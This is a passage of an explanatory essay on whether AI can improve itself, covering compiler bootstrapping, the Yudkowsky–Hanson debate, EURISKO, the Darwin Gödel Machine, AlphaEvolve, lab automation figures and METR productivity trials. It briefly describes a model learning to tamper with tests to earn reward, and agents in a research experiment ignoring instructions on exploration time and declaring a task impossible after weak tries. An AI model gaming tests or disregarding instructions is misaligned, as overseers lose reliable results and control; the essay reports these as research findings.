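The argument depends heavily on how much more computation each design needs than the one before. Suppose computers do all the design work, each generation is twice as fast as the last, and the first design takes two years. If each design needs twice as much computation as the one before, every generation takes two years and progress is exponential. If it needs only 1.5 times as much, the second generation takes 1.5 years, the third takes a little over 1.1 years, and infinitely many generations fit into eight years. If it needs three times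 as much, the second generation takes three years, the third takes 4.5 years, and progress slows down.

The essay gives no measurements to show that the true figure is two. IBM's experience suggests how hard it would be to measure. Darringer and colleagues report that one type of workstation could simulate 350 clock cycles a second of a processor with a million transistors, but only 10 cycles a second of an eight-processor system with 128 million transistors. The larger system thus needed 35 times as much computation per cycle, though it had 128 times as many transistors. But its eight processors were identical, and the simulator saved computation by handling them together. More complicated machines also need more cycles of testing. The figure could be above or below two, and it could change over time.

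Readers of the essay also objected that a better algorithm can achieve what many doublings of computing power could not. One commenter cited RSA-129, a 129-digit number published as a code-breaking challenge. Early estimates held that factoring it would take an astronomically long time, but new factoring methods made the job feasible within decades. In a similar case from the essay, extra computing power did nothing for some of the best Go programs of the 1990s, but after programmers adopted a new search method, each doubling of power improved the programs by roughly the same amount. A steady return on computing power is therefore compatible with occasional jumps from better algorithms, and an AI system that was good at finding algorithms might make those jumps more common.

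### A compiler that compiles itself

Software has its own kind of bootstrapping, and here we can see exactly why the improvement stops. People write programs as source code, in a language they can read, but a computer's processor can carry out only machine code. A compiler translates source code into machine code. Since a compiler is itself a program, an earlier compiler can translate it.

Suppose that programmers want a good compiler for a new language. They might proceed as follows:

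1. They write a crude compiler by some other means, perhaps directly in machine code. It translates correctly, but the programs it produces run slowly.
2. They write the source code of a better compiler in the new language. This one is designed to produce programs that run fast.
3. They use the crude compiler to translate that source code. The result, which can be called version 1, produces fast programs, because that is what its source code tells it to do. But version 1 itself runs slowly, because the crude compiler translated it.
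4. They use version 1 to translate the same source code again. The result, version 2, produces fast programs and also runs fast.
5. They use version 2 to translate the same source code once more. The result, version 3, is identical to version 2.

Step 5 yields nothing new because versions 1 and 2 follow the same source code. They run at different speeds, but they turn any given text into the same machine code, assuming that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. Version 1 translates the source code into version 2, so version 2 translates it into an identical version 3. If version 1 takes an hour to do the translation, version 2 might take half an hour, and version 3 and every later version will then take half an hour too. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, check for errors by testing whether the second and third versions match.

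Someone has to change the source code to improve the compiler further. A fast compiler makes this slightly easier by reducing the time programmers spend waiting, but it doesn't help them decide what to change. Compiling can also carry a hidden flaw from the old compiler into the new one.

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* article, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that a compiler can improve itself, but only up to a point, and that we have no good reason to think an AI program could go on improving itself without limit. He compared running an AI program as capable as an average programmer a hundred times faster for a year to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with nothing to do but a programming task. Chiang doubted that the person would produce a program more intelligent than himself.

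*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, an online reply to Chiang, argues that the comparison with a person is misleading because developers can give an AI system more computing power, while nobody can attach a second brain to their own. Adding computing power has been the most reliable way to improve such systems, and developers do not have to understand the resulting network. The reply also points out that Chiang imagined improvement in large steps, such as a person with an IQ of 300 producing one with an IQ of 350. A step from 300 to 301 is easier to believe, and fifty such steps would also reach 350.

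The point about small steps depends on the steps not shrinking. If each of the fifty is smaller than the last, the total may never reach 350, just as the series of design improvements never added up to 22%. Computing power is a better answer to Chiang, because it means an AI system is not limited by the text of its own program in the way a compiler is. But if the extra power comes from people buying more chips, progress can continue for as long as they keep paying, which falls short of self-sustaining acceleration because that needs no growth in outside inputs.

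A more basic difference is that a compiler doesn't learn from running. It receives the same source code and applies the same rules each time. An AI system that does research can propose a change to its successor, test it, and use the result to choose the next change. It can also learn from data that earlier versions never saw. In terms of the five steps, the AI system would be writing new source code as well as translating it. This removes the reason a compiler stops improving, though improvement could still slow down because experiments are expensive or good changes become harder to find.

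### The human part of the loop

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that past bootstrapping is a poor guide to AI. Every earlier loop, he said, depended on human brains, which did not improve even as people gained better knowledge, methods and tools. An AI system that rewrote its own ways of thinking would improve the thing that makes the improvements, so he thought nobody could predict the outcome by extending the old trends.

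The work of Cray and Kisch shows how an unimproved part of the loop limits the time saved. Suppose engineers take eight weeks to write the equations for a new computer and four weeks to check them. If a program cuts the checking to a few hours, the job shrinks from twelve weeks to a little over eight. If the next computer runs the checking program a thousand times faster, the job still takes eight weeks, because the extra speed saves only those few hours. To save more time, the engineers need programs that do some of the writing, which IBM did not have for another quarter of a century.

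This explains well why faster computers did not bring about ever faster design. It also answers much of Naam's argument from Intel, where faster chips sped up simulation and layout but not the engineers' thinking. Even if one counts an engineer and his computer as a single thinking system, the part that decided what to build never got any faster. The system as a whole has still improved enormously, and a modern engineer with synthesis software can design things that were out of reach for an engineer with a slide rule.

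Yudkowsky's argument does not establish that taking people out of the loop would cause an explosion. Once people no longer limit the pace, some other step will, such as manufacturing chips or running experiments. Hanson also questioned whether the new loop would be as different as Yudkowsky claimed. He pointed out that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new ways of growing, and that whether AI is just another example depends on which features one compares. That is hard to settle in the abstract, but Hanson offered a concrete case.

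t is hard to settle that in the abstract, but Hanson had a concrete case to offer.

In the early 1960s, Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, proposed to build tools that would help people think and work together. He wanted the first users to be the people who built such tools, so that his group could use each set of tools to make a better one. He called this strategy bootstrapping. Hanson compared it with UberTool, an imaginary company whose founders claim that their tools for improving tools will let them outgrow the rest of the economy. Engelbart was the closest real example Hanson could find. Engelbart foresaw much of modern computing and his group used what it built, but it never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Other people took up the ideas over the following decades.

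Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse and a better text editor speed up only a small part of what an inventor does, so each round of improvement adds little to the next. Faster checking at Univac had the same limitation, because engineers still spent weeks or months inventing the logic. Engelbart's experience is therefore good evidence that using one's own tools is not enough for a runaway, but it provides little evidence about tools that could do most of an inventor's work.

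### Aeroplanes do not design aeroplanes

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, the programmer Anthony Berglas (2008) argues that AI differs from other technologies because a truly intelligent computer could program a more intelligent one. "Aeroplanes do not design new aeroplanes," he writes, and biotechnology does not develop new biotechnology, so human intelligence limits progress in those fields.

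The contrast holds for aeroplanes. An aeroplane provides transport, which is a very small part of designing one. A faster aeroplane might get an engineer to a meeting sooner, but it will not help him design a wing. Design consists largely of processing information, which is what computers do, so a better computer directly helps people design the next one.

But ordinary computers fall between Berglas's two cases. They have helped design their successors since the 1950s without being intelligent, and progress in computing has still depended on human intelligence. The important factors are how much of the work the machine can do and whether that includes the part that limits the pace of progress.

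Berglas also assumes that a machine about as intelligent as a person must be able to understand and improve a copy of itself. The history of chips makes this doubtful. Designing the 486 took about a hundred people and a large collection of software. A machine with the abilities of one engineer would be like one more member of that team. Many copies of it might do the team's work, but then the argument depends on the number of copies rather than the intelligence of any one machine.

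### How far the precedent reaches

The history of computers supports a modest version of the claim that AI help is necessary. Intel could not design larger chips just by hiring more people, and without design programs its growth would have slowed or stopped. If AI research becomes more complicated in a similar way, developers may need AI systems just to maintain their present rate of progress, long before runaway improvement becomes an issue.

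This history also suggests that nobody will be able to name the day machines begin to design machines. In the about 35 years between the program that checked Cray and Kisch's equations and the 486, people handed one task after another to computers while continuing to decide what to build.

Those decades are a poor guide to how AI will develop, however. Programmers had to write a separate tool for each task, and a layout program could never learn to do simulation, even on a faster computer. A general AI system might take over many tasks at once, including some for which nobody had written a tool. The precedent is most reliable while AI only assists human researchers. It becomes much less reliable if AI systems start choosing which ideas to pursue, because no earlier computer did that.

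## What the process would look like

People who talk about AI improving itself usually mean one of two processes. In one, a single program rewrites its own code, and the new version rewrites it again. In the other, a company uses its current AI model to help build the next one, which helps build the one after that. The early technique of having a compiler translate itself resembles the first process, and Intel's use of older computers to design new chips is an early example of the second.

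Yudkowsky calls a program of the first kind a "seed AI". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection of quotations, includes his description of it as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay on research tools, treats that picture as mythology. In its account, many specialized tools automate routine tasks, and researchers combine them into larger workflows.

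### One program that rewrites itself

Researchers have wanted to build a program of the first kind since the field began. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed self-improvement among seven topics to study. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) recounts how, over the next half century, one program after another learned for a while and then got stuck at a disappointingly low level. Many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy".

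Two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat came closest to proving them wrong. The first, AM, explored mathematics in the 1970s. It stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made small changes to these programs to produce new concepts. For example, it got squaring by requiring the two numbers in a multiplication to be the same. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which results to pursue. AM started with simple ideas about sets and got as far as prime numbers. After that it found little of interest, because heuristics that suited sets were a poor guide to more advanced mathematics.

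Lenat designed his next program, EURISKO, to change its heuristics as well as its concepts, so that it could improve its own method of improvement. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1983 that Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp function often produces another meaningful function. Lisp has no such relationship with heuristics, so small changes to them almost always produced useless rules. Lenat therefore gave EURISKO a special language in which small changes to a heuristic were more likely to make sense. This helped for a time, but the improvement came from Lenat rather than EURISKO, which eventually stopped making progress too.

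Hall attributes the ceiling to the growing difficulty of search. A program that finds improvements by trying changes gets larger as it improves, and a larger program can be changed in far more ways. Suppose a program has 10 parts, each with 20 possible replacements, and the next improvement requires the right change to three parts at once. The program has about a million combinations to try. If it grows to 100 parts, it has about 1.3 billion. Unless it gets much better at predicting which changes will work, it soon stops finding improvements.

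Hall nevertheless thought unlimited self-improvement was possible and gave two examples. The first was evolution, which also searches and builds, and by the same reasoning should have stopped at single-celled life. It did not, so there must be some technique that keeps the search manageable as complexity grows. The second, which he found more convincing, was science. Each scientist has limits, but the scientific community as a whole does not appear to. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

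The scientific community is a weaker example than Hall supposed, because it has kept up its pace by adding researchers, as in chip research. A community of machines would probably need to grow too, so Hall's argument depends on people or machines making more and more copies of the machines.

Hall concluded that any takeoff would be slower than Vinge and others feared, because it would require a community of machines, each as capable as a research scientist. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, since automatic programming was one of the least developed branches of AI. But programming became one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems could do well, which revived the possibility of programs that rewrite themselves.

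### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A language model trained on large amounts of human code can propose changes that are likely to make sense, an ability EURISKO lacked. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to rewrite a program. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test instead.

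Their program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favoured agents that scored well and had few offspring, but every agent in the archive had some chance.
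2. The parent examined the logs of its own test results and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added that feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the most promising agents went on to a larger set.
5. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

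Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents, the best agent scored 38%. Luck probably explains much of the difference between 38% and 30.7%, because the top scorer among many agents on a small test is likely to be one that happened to suit that test.

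The new features were ones a programmer might add to their own tools. The agents could now view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and replace one passage without rewriting the rest. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the self-improvement mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence of bootstrapping because it indicates that improved agents were better at making further improvements. The archive also mattered, because when the system kept only the latest working version, a bad change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded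 them.

The agents could not edit the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive, or change the language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run. Better tools help an agent use its model's abilities, but every idea for a new feature and every line of code still comes from the model, so rewriting the tools achieves little more once they no longer limit the model.

After the run, Zhang and colleagues put other models into the first and best agents and tested them on SWE-bench again:

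| Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The same code scored from 33.0% to 59.5%, depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude model with the original tools, but clearly better with the improved tools. The improved tools therefore raised some models' scores much more than others', and an agent that can change only its tools has no control over that difference.

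Later projects have removed some of the restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by evaluating an agent together with all its descendants. But a self-rewriting program would have to train a new model to improve on the underlying one. Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because it takes so much computing power. A program that did this would be doing what AI companies do when they build a successor to their current model.

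### How one model helps make the next

Building a new model involves several kinds of work, and AI does much more of some than of others.

Researchers begin by choosing what to investigate, such as a way for a model to remember more of a long conversation. People still make these choices. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, reports that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda. But AI helps with smaller choices within a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which the company's AI model, Claude, chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

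The next job is writing code, which AI has taken over more than any other job. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. People mostly describe what they want and check the result. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

A model also needs data to learn from. Developers use existing models to write some of the training examples and to filter out poor ones, but people decide what the data should teach. AI agents working alone often choose data badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents relied on small data sets that they had made up or picked by hand. It also cites an AI Village project in which agents had the same problem when they tried to train a model.

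Researchers usually test an idea on small models before they spend money on a large one. Agents can write these experiments, run many of them at once, and fix errors. When the goal is to improve a single number, they sometimes do better than people. Kirgis and colleagues list several such cases, including one in which agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. Automation has risen in every category of OpenAI's research activity since the start of 2026, according to company figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, but people still direct the work.

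Much of a modern model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, the same method of trial and scoring that AlphaChip used. Someone has to design the scoring, and a mistake can teach the model the wrong behavior. For example, a model that earns points whenever its program passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. Developers can use AI to grade answers that no simple rule can score, but people still decide what to reward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead an AI system to valid solutions.

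Finally, developers evaluate the new model. Software runs it through large sets of tasks, and other models grade some of its answers. People choose the tests and decide whether a higher score reflects a real improvement. As the Polyglot scores illustrate, it may do so only partly.

AI can sometimes help with several of these jobs at once. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. This is a clear example of one model helping to make another, but outsiders have little information about it, and OpenAI's 81-page report on the model does not mention it.

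### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-documented case of an AI system that makes it cheaper to train its successors. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and Google has used it to speed up Gemini's training.

A person first gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts that it may change, and writes a function that scores any version automatically. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

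1. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version of the program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It gives these versions and their scores to Gemini, which proposes edits. A fast Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a slower, more capable one supplies occasional better ones.
3. It applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
4. It saves promising programs in the database for later rounds.

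This resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that AlphaEvolve usually improves other programs and not itself.

To train Gemini, Google's chips multiply large grids of numbers. A small program called a kernel divides each multiplication into tiles that the chip can handle. The best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and the chip's details, so engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule and scored each candidate by how fast the kernel ran on real chips. The researchers collected grid shapes from actual use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half to check the result.

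The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering, but Google DeepMind (2025) said in its announcement that the engineering used to take weeks.

The gap between 23% and 1% exists because the kernel takes up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%.

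AlphaEvolve also improved other parts of Google's computing:

- **Data centres.** It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing power across all of Google's data centres, which would otherwise sit idle.
- **Chips.** It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google chip. Ordinary design software caught the same redundancy independently at a later stage.
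- **Attention.** It sped up one version of the program that carries out attention, a central calculation in language models, by up to 32.5%.

These gains form a feedback loop, because faster training helps Google build better Gemini models, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with better models. But the loop is still weak. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, it grows by 1% about every three days, so a 1% cut in training time is equivalent to roughly three days of that growth. Halving the training time would take about 70 such cuts, each made on top of the last.

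AlphaEvolve also works only on problems that a computer can score. A kernel is easy to score because a computer can measure its running time. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring experiments by hand are beyond AlphaEvolve's scope, and that people still set its goals while it works out how to reach them.

### How much of the work AI has taken over

AI companies compare the handover to a career. Anthropic likens Claude to an employee who starts with specific tasks, such as fixing a broken button. With experience, the employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and works out how to reach it. The most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on.

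One of OpenAI's goals was a "research intern" that does clearly specified research jobs under people's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. The intern corresponds roughly to the first level of Anthropic's career ladder and perhaps part of the second. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" that would advance AI research under human supervision. Its description of this system leaves open how far the system would choose its own problems.

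Sarma and colleagues propose their own taxonomy of activity related to self-improvement. They also point out that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Both are useful markers because they concern what a system decides, whereas a goal stated as a job title leaves a company a lot of room to decide when it has succeeded.

The companies have also published figures for how much of the work AI does, but these measure different things:

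| Figure | What it measures | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| 26% | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "led" in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| 3.1 | Workdays of agent labour for each human workday at OpenAI | OpenAI |

The code figure is weak evidence of who had the ideas. An engineer might spend a week working out a three-line change while Claude writes thousands of lines of routine tests. Sarma and colleagues report that several leading companies now say AI writes most of their new code, so Anthropic is not unusual in this.

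The 26% figure comes closer to measuring research. It is the share of work at level 4 on Anthropic's automation scale, where Claude leads and people supervise. Anthropic reported it in September 2026 and put the share for February at under 1%. The rise is very large, but Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which may be too high or may separate leading from helping differently than a human rater would. Nobody outside the company has checked the ratings.

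OpenAI's figure measures how much work people hand to agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent might spend three days on something that a person would have done in an hour or would never have bothered to do.

Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of a company's research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. The last would be the most informative for judging whether AI is driving its own progress. Without it, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that some people see the use of AI in AI research as the beginning of Good's feedback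 loop, while others see human researchers using ordinary tools.

### Agents attempt two research papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do research without a person directing them. They wanted a better test than the two in common use. Benchmarks give agents a number to improve, which leaves out most of what makes research difficult. Some developers instead submit AI-written papers to conferences, but conference reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

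The researchers therefore found two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. They gave an agent the central question from each paper, without the findings, and had an original author grade its answer like a conference submission. The answers were not online for the agent to look up, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

One paper addressed how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other addressed how to detect when a table's data have changed so much that a model trained for such tables may no longer be reliable. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments, and full web access. It could also create helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

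The authors rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the data paper got 1. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the data paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no such signal could work after trying a few without success.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the researchers' collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine out of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

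The research went wrong because the agents gave up on sensible first ideas after small, weak tests. The graders recognized those ideas as similar to their own early approaches. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days arguing that the task could not be done.

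Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000. Both ignored instructions about how long to explore, and both wrote papers that the conference would have rejected without review for exceeding the page limit. However, the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better.

To check whether their software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real data set with the kind of change it was supposed to detect, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It also failed to make an original contribution.

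The experiment has serious limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they could not simply report that they had failed. These limitations don't make it likely that the papers were actually good, since both graders gave detailed reasons and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

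It is less clear how much the result matters for AI progress. Companies might improve their models mainly by raising scores on well-defined metrics, which agents do well, and need relatively few original ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited the model's ability to do AI research. Their result describes what agents could do in mid-2026 and may not hold for long, and they plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

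### Checking and judging

People still choose the main research questions, decide what to reward and measure, and approve the results. AI companies would have to hand these jobs over to a model before it could design its own successor. The jobs require verification, which means telling whether a piece of work is correct and useful, and research judgement, which includes choosing a promising question and knowing when to abandon an approach.

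Verification is easy to hand over when a computer can do the measuring, as it did for AlphaEvolve's kernel. It is harder for ordinary code, because a program can pass its tests and still be badly designed, which is partly why people at Anthropic still have so much to review. Research is even harder to verify, but the AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did fairly well. One criticized the personas agent for using hand-picked traits, as did the human grader. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

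The agents had accurate criticism but responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. They could have made a fresh start by creating helper agents with no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely did, even though they regularly used helpers for other purposes. In this experiment, research judgement was the harder of the two to hand over.

The two abilities are connected, because a reliable reviewer could help train better judgement. Developers could use its verdicts as scores in reinforcement learning to teach a model which research decisions lead to good papers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this might bring quick progress. But they cannot tell how reliable their AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting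 early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. To find out whether AI can verify research, someone would have to test the reviewers on a mixture of strong and weak papers that experts had already judged.

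## How much faster AI has made AI research so far

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks without AI. An AI system takes over eight weeks of the work and does it ten times faster, in 0.8 weeks. The other two weeks of work don't change, so the project now takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so it could go at most five times faster.

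Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This overall factor, the uplift, is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. The share of work AI does sets a ceiling on the uplift but doesn't determine it. Claude's 80% share of Anthropic's merged code doesn't set that ceiling because it is a share of lines, not of working time, and engineers also spend time deciding what to build and checking the result. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, and choosing among them still takes people time.

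The uplift also depends on whether the share is of the working day before or after AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours a day and spends four hours in meetings. If AI makes coding four times faster, the researcher does 16 hours' worth of coding and four hours of meetings in an eight-hour day, an uplift of 2.5. But if coding took four hours a day *before* AI, the same coding now takes one hour, so the day's work takes five hours instead of eight and the uplift is 1.6. The higher figure assumes that all the extra coding is worth doing.

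### Randomized trials

The most reliable evidence comes from randomized trials, because they don't rely on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

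The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had saved them 20% of their time. In a later report on surveys, METR (2026) noted that people in this trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their code very well, and none of the work was AI research as such. METR therefore started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a wider range of projects. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first trial:

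| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI apparently saved time in the second trial, but both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and 5% to 25% depending on the context.

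METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

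A trial can miss a large gain if developers withhold even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, two of them take one hour each and the rest still take ten, so the total falls from 100 hours to 82. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will show no gain.

Other problems arose after developers submitted their tasks, and these problems get worse as AI tools improve. Some developers did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken.

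One solution is to give everyone AI but vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

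This trial is the closest of METR's to actual AI research, and nobody had to work without AI. But it measures only the speedup from one model to the next, not the total speedup from using AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. The task is also to improve a single number, which is the kind of task AI does best.

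### What researchers report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover a person's whole job, but their weakness is that respondents have to imagine how the past month would have gone without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the *value* of their work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question's wording.

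People can honestly report a larger gain in speed than in value, because AI changes which tasks they choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week. Without AI, the researcher would have used a simple chart, so the display adds less value than the time saved suggests. METR considers value the better guide to how much people contribute to AI progress.

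Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistaken estimates in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

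Records of people's work have the same problem with task choice. METR took 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff and had a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings for the seven ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits, partly because the model usually gave longer estimates than people did. In one check on eight pieces of work, the staff member would have skipped nearly half of the work, measured by time, if AI had not been available.

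Staff at AI companies report larger gains, and their estimates are rising. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic tried to avoid the problem of task choice by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway, but it still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. By the autumn, staff who used the company's best unreleased model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before.

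The rise from 4 to 12 is better evidence than either number alone, since a constant exaggeration would cancel out. But the exaggeration may have grown, because as AI speeds up more low-value tasks, people may do more of them and count the time saved.

Researchers give a lower figure when asked about trade-offs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's internal measurements, describes a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, each person does about 1.7 times as much. The question is hypothetical, but it makes researchers compare AI with something whose value they know.

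### Faster code and more of it

Anthropic also tests each new model on a task that resembles a small piece of AI research. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

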